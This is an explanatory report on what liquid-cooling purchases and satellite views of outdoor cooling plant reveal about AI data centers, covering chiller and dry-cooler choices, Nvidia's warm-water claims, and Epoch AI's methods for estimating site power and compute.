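Cooling parts closer to the chip usually reveal more about it, because they more often have to match the shape of a particular server. Quick disconnects are an exception. They are closer to the chip than the rack manifold but reveal less about it, because they follow an open standard while the manifold has to match a particular set of trays. Coolant is another exception, since it flows within millimeters of the chip but is one of the least informative purchases.

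A more detailed order also makes it easier to tell whether the equipment is for an AI cluster. A part number containing "GB300" identifies the chip, but an order for "5,000 cold plates" could be for ordinary processors in a scientific supercomputer.

Manufacturers design CDUs to work with many kinds of equipment. LiquidStack's *CDU-1MW Coolant Distribution Unit* (2026) advertises a "universal" model for virtually any direct-to-chip system, and Rittal's *SK 3343.200 Coolant Distribution Unit* (2026) describes one for equipment with either general-purpose processors or GPUs. A CDU can also supply rear-door heat exchangers instead of cold plates. IBM's *Cooling distribution unit suppliers* gives specifications for such units, and Vertiv recommends its 2.3 MW model for both cold plates and rear-door heat exchangers.

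That model also carries Nvidia's "DSX Ready" label, according to Gadgets Magazine's *VERTIV COOLCHIP CDU 2300 QUALIFIES AS NVIDIA DSX READY FOR AI FACTORIES* (2026). The label is evidence that the CDU suits Nvidia's AI facilities, but not that a particular buyer has such a facility, since the product is also sold to everyone else.

A floor plan showing how many racks share each CDU could let an observer distinguish very dense racks from moderately dense ones. CoolIT Systems' 2 MW unit, for example, serves up to 12 GB200 racks or 74 enterprise racks. The enterprise racks work out at 27 kW each, which is dense for a company server hall but well within the range of air cooling.

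Some operators order CDUs before they know which chips they will buy, so these orders can't show which chips a cluster will use. Lagonsin reports that Trane aims its newest CDU at these customers, and that one design is meant to work with AI chips from different companies. Schneider Electric markets its 3.5 MW unit partly on letting operators adjust the balance of liquid and air cooling as they settle on their workloads. Flexible equipment is attractive because, as ASHRAE warns, a CDU that takes a year to arrive may already be out of date.

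### Who places the order?

AI data center operators seldom need to buy cold plates. Lenovo builds them into the trays at the factory and tests the complete rack before shipping it. Other operators use rack integrators, companies that assemble servers, networking and storage into finished racks. According to ASHRAE, integrators' tasks include installing CDUs and manifolds and connecting the cold plates. Server makers and integrators therefore tend to be the ones who order chip-specific cooling parts from cold-plate suppliers, and they need not name the data center where the parts will go.

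Repairs are a partial exception. Lenovo recommends that customers keep spare trays on site equal to at least 2 percent of those in use. For the 100 MW site that would be about 250 spare compute trays, each with its own cold plates. But an observer who sees an order for a GB300 tray already knows which chip it contains, and would learn nothing new from the cold plates inside it.

Room air handlers, chillers and most of the pipework are part of the building, so a contractor often buys them. These orders are easier to connect to an address, but they provide little information about the servers.

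CDUs can be bought by either route. A unit in a technical corridor is part of the building's mechanical plant, and a contractor might order it with the pumps and pipes. An operator can also buy CDUs directly from a specialist such as CoolIT, or from the company that supplies the servers. HPE offers both in-row and rack-mounted cooling for its GB200 racks, and Supermicro's *In-Row Coolant Distribution Unit (CDU)* describes a 1.8 MW unit that works with Supermicro's own cooling tower. Motivair makes both cold plates and CDUs, so knowing the supplier is not always enough to tell which part it sold.

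If the CDUs come inside the racks, there might be no separate order for them. The contractor would still have to pipe facility water to every rack, and those pipes might be the only sign of liquid cooling in the building's own purchases.

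## Do chillers and dry coolers give an AI site away?

Satellites can often photograph outdoor cooling plant, unlike the parts inside a rack. How much the plant reveals about the servers depends on how warm their cooling water can be, because that determines whether the building needs refrigeration.

### Water temperature and the weather

Water can't leave a dry cooler colder than the outdoor air. In practice it leaves a few degrees warmer, because closing the gap takes a much larger radiator. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) gives 5°C as a rule of thumb for the difference, so on a 30°C day a dry cooler can supply water at about 35°C. If the servers need colder water, the builder has to add chillers or evaporate water.

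ASHRAE classifies liquid-cooled equipment by the warmest facility water it accepts. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (Ko, Sur and colleagues, 2026) lists the classes, and the last column of the table shows the result of applying Masanet's rule to each.

| ASHRAE class | Warmest facility water | Hottest day a dry cooler alone can handle |
|---|---|---|
| W17 | 17°C | 12°C |
| W27 | 27°C | 22°C |
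| W32 | 32°C | 27°C |
| W40 | 40°C | 35°C |
| W45 | 45°C | 40°C |
| W+ | above 45°C | above 40°C |

ASHRAE added W40 in the latest edition of its guidelines. According to Upsite, which sells airflow equipment to data centers, several manufacturers were designing products for water at around 40°C, and few could run consistently above 45°C.

Ko and colleagues simulated a data center in Tampa, Florida, and found that a dry cooler could not hold 32°C water there in summer, as expected from the table, but could hold 45°C water. Over a few days of the simulation, a chiller and cooling tower supplying 12°C water drew 260 to 386 kW, while the fans of a dry cooler supplying 45°C water to the same servers drew 9 to 17 kW.

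A wet cooling tower can cool water below the temperature of the air. Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026) modeled liquid-cooled data centers in 57 cities in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*. In their model, data centers with towers could run without chillers for at least 99.5 percent of the year in every climate zone if the racks accepted coolant at 33°C. With dry coolers, the racks had to accept 49°C to achieve the same result. Builders still have a reason to prefer dry coolers, because towers use a lot of water and Masanet counts more than 120 American policy proposals and measures on data center water use since January 2025.

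### A 38-degree day

If the outdoor air is at 38°C, a dry cooler can supply water at 43°C, which is cold enough for servers that accept facility water at 45°C.

In the old-fashioned air-cooled hall described earlier, water returns from the room at 13°C. When the outdoor air is 38°C, a dry cooler would heat this water, so chillers have to handle the whole load. A more modern hall might supply its servers with air at 25°C, but the water that cools this air has to be colder than that, so the hall would also need chillers on such a day.

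The result for the liquid-cooled site is less certain than it looks because Nvidia's 45°C figure applies to the coolant entering the rack, not to the building's water. Vertiv rates its CDUs with a 4°C gap between the two. At that gap, facility water at 43°C produces coolant at 47°C, 2°C too warm.

The builder could make up this shortfall with bigger dry coolers, or with bigger CDUs that work at a gap of 2°C, the value Ko and colleagues use. The builder could also add a small chiller to remove only the last 2 degrees, which engineers call trim cooling. If the facility water returns from the CDUs at 51°C and has to go back at 41°C, the dry coolers can cool it to 43°C and the chiller can do the rest, which is about a fifth of the heat. Two sites with identical racks in the same town could therefore have quite different outdoor plant, depending on how much their builders spent on heat exchangers.

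Builders also have to plan for the hottest hours of the year. Zhang and colleagues calculate that with rack coolant at 45°C, dry coolers would be enough for 99.5 percent of the year on 77 percent of the world's land. An operator who can't slow the chips down during the remaining hours, about 44 a year, may have to buy chillers that almost never run, and the order form doesn't show how often they will run.

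### Nvidia's statement of January 2026

On January 5, 2026, Jensen Huang said at the Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas that Vera Rubin racks take water at 45°C, and that at this temperature "no water chillers are necessary for data centers" (quoted in Gray 2026, *Nvidia’s Vera Rubin Has Chilling Effect on HVAC Industry*).

Investors sold shares in chiller makers the next day. Bloomberg's *Data-Center Cooling Stocks Sink After Nvidia CEO's CES Talk* (2026) reports that Johnson Controls closed down 6.2 percent, Trane 2.5 percent and Modine 7.5 percent. Modine had fallen by as much as 21 percent during the day. Data centers accounted for only about 10 percent of Trane's sales, according to a Barclays estimate in Chauhan (2026), *Data center cooling-related stocks drop after Nvidia CEO Huang's comments*. Facilities Dive, a trade publication, found that most of the affected companies other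 than Johnson Controls had largely recovered by Thursday. But by Gray's figures, Modine closed on Thursday only about 3 percent above its Tuesday low.

In Fierce Network's *Supercomputers can stay chill with hot water says Nvidia*, Alex Cordovil of the market research firm Dell'Oro pointed out that an Nvidia engineer had already made the same argument in a 2024 keynote, promising "a dry cooler everywhere in the world". Huang said that Rubin's water would be no warmer than that of the previous generation, Grace Blackwell, which includes the GB200.

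In Haddon (2026), *What does NVIDIA Rubin really mean for data centre cooling?*, LiquidStack's chief executive, Joe Capes, puts the coolant temperature limit before Rubin at 40°C. But another supplier, DCX, told Haddon that it had built GB200 sites designed for 44°C, and Lenovo publishes flow rates for 45°C coolant in its GB300 rack. Some builders could therefore have left out most of their chillers before Rubin, though OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, has Blackwell racks and still uses air-cooled chillers.

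The bigger change with Rubin is that its racks give off almost no heat to the air. Water at 45°C is too warm to cool a room for ordinary equipment, so a site with some air-cooled machines needs a second, colder loop. In the Tampa simulation, Ko and colleagues had to add a small chiller to the warm-water design just to cool the room air. A Rubin site can use a smaller chiller for this than a GB200 site of the same power.

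Operators have other reasons to keep chillers. Eric Williams of Compass, which builds data centers for large cloud companies, told Haddon that these customers often choose to run some workloads cooler, for performance and to reduce risk, and that they had not consistently asked for warmer water. Compass designs its buildings for 80 percent liquid and 20 percent air cooling, with room to change the mix, because tenants may bring storage, networking or other companies' chips with different temperature limits.

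Sources disagree about whether warm coolant reduces performance. Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* says the processors run at full performance with coolant at 45°C. Cordovil says operators have preferred to keep GPUs slightly cooler to get the highest clock speeds. Zhang and colleagues find that servers draw more power as the coolant gets warmer, so the temperature with the lowest PUE does not always use the least electricity. These claims are compatible if a chip meets its specification at 45°C but performs slightly better, or uses slightly less power, when colder.

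Some of the people who defended chillers work for companies that sell them. Haddon quotes Richard Whitmore of Motivair, who called Nvidia's proposal an "ideal state", but Motivair's parent company, Schneider Electric, makes chillers. Williams is more persuasive because Compass has to pay for chillers and would save money by leaving them out.

Nvidia has since described the need for chillers more cautiously. In *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, Nvidia's director of data center cooling, Ali Heydari, says there is "maybe 1% of the year when we might need chillers in some climates". Nvidia's current planning guidance suggests that a site in Ireland may need trim cooling only in the hottest part of the year, while one in Arizona may need it for much of the year and full refrigeration in the worst heat.

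### What builders have ordered since

Nvidia's August 2026 reference design for Rubin sites includes chillers. It places them in two utility buildings, one at each end of the data center, with dry coolers outside. The plant supplies warmer water to the CDUs and cooler water to the air handlers. Nvidia says that 45°C coolant lets a site avoid "full mechanical chilling", which is a weaker claim than Huang's.

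Microsoft is the clearest case of a large buyer preparing for these racks. Microsoft (2026) says its Fairwater AI data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta can take Vera Rubin racks without expensive changes to the cooling. According to notes by the supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood, over 90 percent of the Wisconsin facility uses dry cooling, and the rest uses outside air and evaporation. Microsoft planned the site before Huang's speech, so the site can't be a response to the speech. In such descriptions, "dry" means only that no water evaporates, so there could still be a chiller between the servers and the outdoor fans.

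Orders at the Swedish supplier Munters might suggest a shift away from chillers. Before the speech, Munters (2025) announced an $82 million order of chillers for a large AI facility in the United States, with deliveries during 2026. Cooling Post's *Munters lands €195m data centre cooling orders* describes another American customer that ordered air handlers, CDUs and chillers together, for delivery between late 2026 and early 2028. In April 2026, Munters (2026) announced an order of similar size, about 2 billion Swedish kronor, for an "AI factory", with deliveries from early 2027. That order listed CDUs and air handlers but no chillers.

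The difference is weak evidence, because the customer might have bought chillers from another company or already had them. The delivery dates suggest Rubin or later racks, but they would also suit a building designed for several kinds of chip. The air handlers indicate that the customer expects a lot of heat in the room.

Sales figures don't settle the question either. Vertiv (2026) reported that its orders more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, excluding currency effects and acquisitions. But Vertiv also sells power systems, CDUs and several kinds of outdoor plant, so the total could hide a decline in chiller orders.

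AI companies' announcements often don't say whether a site will use chillers or dry coolers. OpenAI says its planned Michigan campus will have a "closed-loop cooling system", and Epoch AI finds that at least six of the seven American sites in OpenAI's Stargate project will use closed-loop liquid cooling that doesn't evaporate water. Air-cooled chillers and dry coolers both fit these descriptions. There is still too little public evidence to say whether operators buy fewer chillers per megawatt for Rubin sites than they did for Blackwell sites.

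### Reading the mix

The table extends the previous section's equipment lists for 100 MW of IT power to the outdoor plant. Its figures are for a hot day and exclude spare machines. The last row uses the 38-degree example, in which chillers remove a fifth of the heat from the warm loop.

| Site | Heat that chillers handle | Heat that dry coolers handle alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary air-cooled servers | 100 MW | none |
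| GB200 racks, cold water throughout | 100 MW | none |
| GB200 racks, warm water for the liquid loop | 28 MW | 72 MW |
| GB200 racks, warm water with trim cooling | about 42 MW | about 58 MW |

Chiller capacity can't distinguish the first two sites. The third and fourth stand out because their dry coolers remove most of the heat even in weather too hot for dry coolers to cool an ordinary hall. Many dry coolers with few chillers are therefore good evidence of warm-water liquid cooling, at least in a hot climate. They are weaker evidence of AI, since scientific supercomputers also use warm water.

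The same combination is much weaker evidence in a cold place. Tate Cantrell, the chief technology officer of the data center company Verne, told Haddon that the company has long operated without chillers in the Nordic countries, even for air-cooled servers. LU-VE Group's *LU-VE Nordics accelerates in data center cooling* (2025) announces the sale of dry coolers to a Swedish data center, and nothing in the purchase points to AI. These are adiabatic dry coolers, which wet the incoming air on warm days to cool it, so they can produce colder water than ordinary dry coolers. An observer who sees dry coolers should therefore compare local summer temperatures with the water temperature that air-cooled servers need. A large site that relies on dry coolers in Phoenix almost certainly has liquid-cooled racks, but one in northern Sweden could hold almost any kind of computing equipment.

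Dry coolers can also release heat from chillers instead of replacing them. In Nvidia's design, indoor chillers pass heat to dry coolers outside, so someone viewing the site from above might see only the dry coolers and conclude that it had no refrigeration. An itemized order is more useful than an overhead view. If the chillers have nearly as much capacity as the dry coolers, the dry coolers are probably just releasing the chillers' heat, and the site may be running on cold water. If the chillers have only a quarter of the dry coolers' capacity, most of the heat must be bypassing the chillers. Backup chillers make this test unreliable, because an operator preparing for heat waves might buy enough of them to handle the whole load for a few days a year.

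Some chillers can also work as dry coolers. Cordovil notes that most manufacturers sell chillers with an economizer mode, in which the compressor switches off and outdoor air cools the water directly. A site with such units could run on warm water nearly all year even if its order for outdoor cooling equipment listed only chillers.

### What a search for chillers would miss

Large chiller orders are an unreliable sign of an AI cluster. They have often accompanied AI construction, as at Abilene and the facility that Munters supplied, but conventional halls order them too. Relying on them could also miss more and more AI clusters, because the sites best able to do without chillers are the new ones with the densest racks.

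Size estimates would also be less accurate. An observer who estimated a site's heat from its chiller capacity would put the third site in the table at 28 MW, little more than a quarter of its real IT power, but would get the conventional site right. The error could be larger with Rubin racks, since less of their heat needs cold water. New AI clusters would then tend to look small compared with older, less powerful buildings.

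Adding the dry coolers' capacity fixes this only if they work independently of the chillers. If they release the chillers' heat, the total counts that heat twice. Spending is no better a measure, because a builder could buy less outdoor plant for the same chips by accepting warmer water. DCX's Maciek Szadkowski told Haddon that in a moderate climate such as northern Virginia's, accepting water at 45°C instead of 35°C could cut spending on heat-rejection equipment by a third.

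## What can be learned from cooling plant seen from above?

Outdoor cooling plant varies so much with climate and water temperature that it is more useful for measuring a known site than for identifying the kind of servers inside. Epoch AI publishes estimates for 99 AI data centers, with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. It estimates that its database covers about 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, though the share could be anywhere from 30 to 79 percent. These estimates are the most thoroughly tested use of cooling plant as evidence, partly because Epoch AI also publishes its mistakes.

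### From fans to megawatts

Analysts usually start with a lead, such as a news story or a company announcement. They then get a satellite image sharp enough to show individual fans, which takes a resolution of about 30 centimeters per pixel or better. Most cooling machines look like rectangular boxes with fans on top, and the fans sometimes appear as dark holes. At OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Epoch AI's analysts saw a row of boxes with 24 fans each and concluded they were air-cooled chillers. Cooling towers have fewer and much larger fans.

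The next step is to estimate how much heat each machine can remove. Epoch AI collected manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products and used regression, a statistical method for fitting a formula to data, to predict capacity from features that are visible from above. These are the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of the machine. Chillers and cooling towers have separate formulas. The rest is arithmetic:

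IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead exists because the plant also removes heat from power supplies and lighting, so the plant's capacity should fall between the IT power and the power of the whole facility. When they lack better information, the analysts assume a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

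One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The formula for towers gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW each. A permit document lists their capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By an industry convention, three gallons a minute correspond to 4,396 watts of heat, so:

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 212 MW

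The estimate is within 1 percent of the permit's figure, but that figure is a flow of water, not an amount of heat. The convention assumes that the water cools by about 5.6°C in the tower, and the same flow would release half the heat if it cooled by half as much.

The building's computers seem to use far less power than its cooling towers could support. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) puts each of the three operating buildings at 79 MW of IT power, or about 95 MW for the whole building at a peak PUE of 1.2. Spare towers, or towers running below their nominal capacity, might explain some of the gap. An analyst who had only the image and assumed a cooling overhead of 1.1 would have estimated 191 MW of IT power, well over twice the figure in the entry. The Omaha comparison is therefore good evidence that analysts can read a tower's capacity from its fans, but much weaker evidence that they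 can estimate IT power from that capacity.

### How far off are the estimates?

According to Epoch AI, product specifications suggest that a machine's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the prediction, depending on the conditions in which it runs, including the temperatures of the water and the air. A satellite can photograph the fans but can't measure the water temperature, and a dry cooler removes roughly twice as much heat if the difference between the water and air temperatures doubles.

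The errors found so far are smaller. In the two cases where the analysts learned the true cooling capacity, their estimates were almost exact. Where they had another figure for comparison, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the model's predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. They expect 80 percent of their IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for an estimate of 100 MW means between about 71 and 140 MW.

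The model's true accuracy is probably a little lower than this. The largest error was bigger before Epoch AI tuned the model, partly on the same reference data. Models generally do better on the cases used to tune them than on new ones. Some of the reference values are themselves estimates.

Mistaking one type of machine for another can cause a much larger error. When the analysts applied their cooling-tower formula to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they got 1.5 gigawatts, which they recognized as unrealistic for a building of that size. They later learned that the machines were air-cooled condensers. The formula gave far too high a result because evaporation lets a cooling tower remove much more heat than a dry machine with similar fans. The analysts might well have believed a result that was only 50 percent too high. An itemized order would have prevented this mistake, since it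 would list the type of machine and probably its rated capacity.

Comparing several kinds of evidence can catch smaller errors. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six sources, including direct reports of the site's power and its own estimates based on chips and cooling equipment. The six figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW of total facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Using only the highest figure would have made its estimate 29 percent higher. Backup generators are another common check because builders often buy enough of them to carry the site's full load, but this is less and less true at the largest AI sites.

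Colossus 1, which xAI built in Memphis, was harder to measure because it has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's calculations ranged from about 200 to 500 MW. The Federation describes this as in line with the published capacity of 300 MW, but a range that wide would also be in line with a capacity of 210 MW or 490 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), which also draws on regulatory filings and company disclosures, gives an IT power of 340 MW.

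The method doesn't work for buildings without obvious cooling fans outside, such as a standard Amazon Web Services data center, which can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI accelerators. Epoch AI's model doesn't cover these buildings, but its analysts can still recognize them in other ways. After The New York Times alerted them to Amazon data centers in Mississippi, they searched images of Madison County, found large new buildings on cleared land and matched them to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They expect the design to become less practical as racks get denser. Until then the gap matters because Amazon is one of the biggest builders. Its New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, is second in Epoch AI's ranking by IT power.

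### Colossus 2 and the missing gigawatt

In January 2026, outsiders used cooling plant to check a company's claim about its own site. On January 17, Elon Musk announced that xAI's Colossus 2, also in Memphis, was operational, and called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". Two days later, Epoch AI replied that the site did not have enough cooling to run 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs at full power, even in winter. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* gives Epoch AI's estimate of the cooling capacity as 350 MW. Epoch AI expected the site to reach a gigawatt in May.

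The analysts said "even in winter" to allow for the weather most favorable to Musk's claim, since air-cooled machines can remove more heat when the air is cold.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) reports from overhead images that the site had 121 air-cooled chillers in September 2025, enough for about 200 MW. By January 13, 2026, an array of dry, air-cooled condensers was nearly complete and two more seemed to be under construction. The entry gives the IT power at that point as 239 MW, below the 350 MW of cooling capacity, perhaps because some of the new plant was not yet running.

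A stock market filing by SpaceX, which now owns xAI, provides a check on these numbers. It describes a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 processors with about 210 MW of "compute power", and a second of 110,000 GB300 processors with 220 MW. Epoch AI takes "compute power" to mean the power of the GPU servers alone, and adds its standard 14 percent for networking and other IT equipment. This gives 239 MW for the first cluster and 490 MW for both. Epoch AI dates the first cluster to October 2025 and the second to April 2026, and finds both consistent with the cooling equipment in the images. If those dates are right, Colossus 2 was running at about a quarter of a gigawatt when Musk made his announcement.

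By mid-June 2026, the entry's estimate had reached 946 MW. The estimate based on the cooling plant alone was about 850 MW, 10 percent lower, and the one based on the power supply was about 900 MW. The forecast of a gigawatt in May was therefore slightly early. Epoch AI's latest figure is 1,246 MW.

The filing is better evidence for the sizes of the clusters than for their dates, because the analysts used the cooling plant to help decide when each cluster came online. Cooling plant limits how many chips can run at once, but a building can hold more, so Musk may also have been counting chips that xAI had received but could not yet run.

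Missing cooling plant is better evidence of a site's power use than finished plant, which shows only how much the building could run. Chips can't run for long without cooling, so a shortage of plant limits the site's power. An operator can raise that limit by bringing in mobile coolers, and Epoch AI allows for this in its forecast of Colossus 2 in 2027.

Analysts judge whether a site is operating by looking for signs that its cooling plant is running. Moving fan blades leave colored artifacts in satellite images, and working cooling towers can give off visible clouds of water vapor. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses both signs at a campus in Inner Mongolia. In March 2026, one building there had its cooling towers in place but showed no vapor, and a crane still stood over it. The analysts did not count it as operational until May, when they could see the fans moving.

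Even a fully operational site seldom uses all its power. Epoch AI says average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance.

### Megawatts are not computing power

Epoch AI converts a site's IT power into computing capacity based on the chips the site uses. If the owner hasn't disclosed the chips, Epoch AI infers them from its records of which chips each company owns, assuming that a chip goes into use about three months after its sale. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft site that opened in the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia's B200.

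The table divides Epoch AI's estimates of computing capacity by its estimates of IT power. The last row is a projection.

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | about 480 |
| Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | about 790 |
| Colossus 1 | 340 MW | 276,000 | about 810 |
| Google Omaha | 237 MW | 199,000 | about 840 |
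| Meta Prometheus | 676 MW | 770,000 | about 1,140 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | about 1,180 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | 769,000 | about 1,210 |
| OpenAI Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | about 1,240 |
| Google Omaha in 2028 | 395 MW | 904,000 | about 2,290 |

New Carlisle has 26 percent more IT power than Abilene but 20 percent less computing capacity, so ranking the two by power would give the wrong order for computing capacity.

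The buildings at Omaha differ even more. Epoch AI gives all five the same IT power of 79 MW. It puts the first, which opened in 2024, at 40,000 H100-equivalents, the second at 48,000 and the third, which opened in 2026, at 111,000. For the two that Google has yet to build, it projects about 304,000 and 401,000 in 2028, but those figures depend on guesses about future Google chips. The existing buildings alone differ by a factor of nearly three.

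Newer buildings don't always provide more computing power per megawatt. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 351 MW and 141,000 H100-equivalents in 2028, which would lower its ratio from about 480 to 400 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Cooling plant looks the same from above whether the racks it serves are full or empty, and Epoch AI's estimates for the campus take into account a report that only about 76 percent of the racks in the surrounding development zone are occupied.

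Among the largest sites, the ratio is rising quickly. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record for IT power has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's analysis of September 2026. Together these rates imply that computing capacity per megawatt at the record-holding sites doubles about every 23 months:

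1 ÷ (1/7 − 1/10) ≈ 23

An observer who kept using the same conversion for two years would therefore underestimate a new leading site by about half.

Uncertainty about the chips adds to the uncertainty about power. If the cooling plant suggests 100 MW and the real figure is between 71 and 140 MW, the site could hold between 34,000 and 174,000 H100-equivalents at the chip-to-power ratios for Horinger and Abilene. Knowing who owns the chips would narrow this range more than counting the fans more accurately would.

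### Smaller sites

All the sites in the table draw more than 100 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how well cooling equipment identifies much smaller data centers, which start to resemble ordinary buildings. They assume about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent and compare the cooling equipment with US government statistics on commercial buildings.

| Size of cluster | Heat | Typical outdoor equipment | How common it is on American commercial buildings |
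|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant | cooling towers on 43% of buildings above 18,500 square meters and 3% of smaller ones |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | central chillers on 3% of buildings, with 19% of all floor space |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 MW | small air-conditioning units | packaged units on 43% of buildings, with 58% of all floor space |

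The largest of these clusters could fit into a building of about 2,000 square meters. A row of cooling towers beside such a small building would reveal it, since towers usually serve buildings many times that size. The chillers of a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents would look like those of many ordinary buildings. A cluster of 100 fits into a 12-meter container and has no distinctive cooling equipment. Better cameras would not help much, because drone images also show only the outside.

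There are also many more small data centers to check than large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide are above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 MW.

The argument for the largest size relies heavily on cooling towers. An AI cluster with warm-water cooling could use dry coolers instead. A large bank of dry coolers beside a small building would also look unusual, but the statistics on towers don't measure how unusual it would be.

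Some direct evidence comes from Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), which Koopmanschap and Barten use to judge what satellite surveillance can detect. The classifier found every data center in its sample above 10 MW. It missed the only four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

Four small sites are too few to establish where detection starts to fail. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the threshold could be anywhere in that range or, with a better classifier, below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. A searcher also needs to know how often the classifier wrongly flags ordinary buildings. If it flagged even 1 percent of them, a search of a million would produce 10,000 false alarms.

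If the detection threshold is about 10 MW, the amount of computing that fits below it is growing. A 10 MW site would hold about 12,000 H100-equivalents at Abilene's ratio of computing to power, and about 23,000 at the ratio projected for Omaha in 2028. Clusters near the threshold in the American export rule of November 2026, about one megawatt of H100s, would be very hard to find from their cooling plant.

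### Data center or AI data center?

These tests all distinguish data centers from other buildings, such as the warehouses and factories that Epoch AI has to rule out or the commercial buildings in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, but a large cloud data center would pass them too.

The error range of 77 to 118 percent also doesn't show whether cooling plant distinguishes AI sites from cloud sites, because it describes how well the model measures sites already in the database. Analysts added most of those sites because other sources had linked them to AI, and analysts generally leave out facilities that opened before 2024. Testing this would require collecting images of both kinds of site, matched for power and climate, and asking analysts to sort them without being told which are which.

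Epoch AI's analysis of the Horinger campus comes closest to this. Builders began clearing land for three zones of the campus at the same time. Epoch AI concludes that the West and South zones later had enough cooling to indicate AI workloads, while the North Zone did not. This comparison is better than most because the zones share a campus and climate, which removes some of the usual reasons for outdoor plant to vary. The conclusion is still an inference, since it hasn't been checked against known workloads.

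Cooling per square meter of floor is a more useful sign of an AI site than total cooling. A cloud site usually needs far more racks, and so a larger building, to give off the same heat as an AI site. Floors are hard to count from directly above, so even this measure can mislead.

Cooling plant does not show what an AI site does. In May 2026, Anthropic signed an agreement to use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* records no major changes at the site between February and mid-June, apart from some solar panels next to it. The whole facility could pass to another AI company without any visible change to its cooling.

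### The dispute over satellite images

Researchers disagree about how useful images of data centers are. In late 2024, Heim and Pilz argued that they are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are hard to determine from images. The Federation of American Scientists summarizes their argument and replies that although images can't show the chips, analysts can use them to verify construction independently and make broad estimates of capacity.

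Its best example is about construction progress rather than cooling. In April 2025, the data center company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations. The Federation's researcher had worked on Epoch AI's database and so had some stake in the method, but anyone can check the Ajman images without that database.

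Heim and Pilz seem to be right about chips, since Epoch AI's estimates of chip types come from sales and ownership records, not from the images. Heim and Pilz were probably too pessimistic about power, if an estimate within a factor of 1.4 is good enough for the purpose, though the images help to measure a site's capacity, not its consumption. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that publicly available images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, or to following what happens in them once construction ends.

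*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, raises a different objection. A government that wants to break an agreement to limit AI training might not need a large campus. Instead of putting 100,000 H100s in one place, it could train a model across 20 data centers with 5,000 each. Each data center would draw about 6 MW, less than any site that Clymer's classifier found.

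Scher and Thiergart accept that liquid cooling might make the newest chips easier to spot, but they think some powerful chips will still be cooled by air. They also expect that a determined state could hide the difference in cooling. They would therefore put more effort into tracking the chips, starting at the few factories that make them, while also monitoring data center construction.

This objection is more serious if training works well across distant sites. Scher and Thiergart point out that Google trained its first Gemini models in several data centers, and argue that a government might accept a cost increase of, say, 30 percent in return for secrecy. Successes like the one at Colossus 2 don't refute this argument, because a company that announces its site is the easiest kind to check. Scher and Thiergart agree that watching data centers may be enough where nobody has much reason to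 hide, as with domestic regulation.

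## Which AI clusters do without liquid cooling?

Some of the largest AI clusters are cooled by air alone. Their builders order fans, filters and servers with ordinary heat sinks, so an observer looking for cold plates or coolant distribution units (CDUs) would miss these clusters. How often companies build air-cooled clusters depends mostly on which chips they buy and what kind of halls they already have.

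### One chip, two kinds of server

You often can't tell how a chip is cooled from its name. Server makers sell Nvidia's H100 in eight-GPU servers that are either air-cooled, with heat sinks and fans, or liquid-cooled, with cold plates. xAI chose liquid-cooled H100 servers for Colossus 1. Meta used air-cooled servers with up to 16,000 H100s to train its Llama 3.1 405B model in 2024. Meta's engineers explained that they had no time to change the cooling infrastructure, so they adapted the server to cool 700-watt GPUs with air.

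Large AI training clusters were usually air-cooled from 2022 to 2024. Newsio's *Amazon Web Services is building equipment to cool Nvidia GPUs* (2025) reports that air cooling was enough for Nvidia chips before the GB200. Google was already using liquid to cool its own AI chips, but a search for cold plates would probably have missed most other large training clusters of that period.

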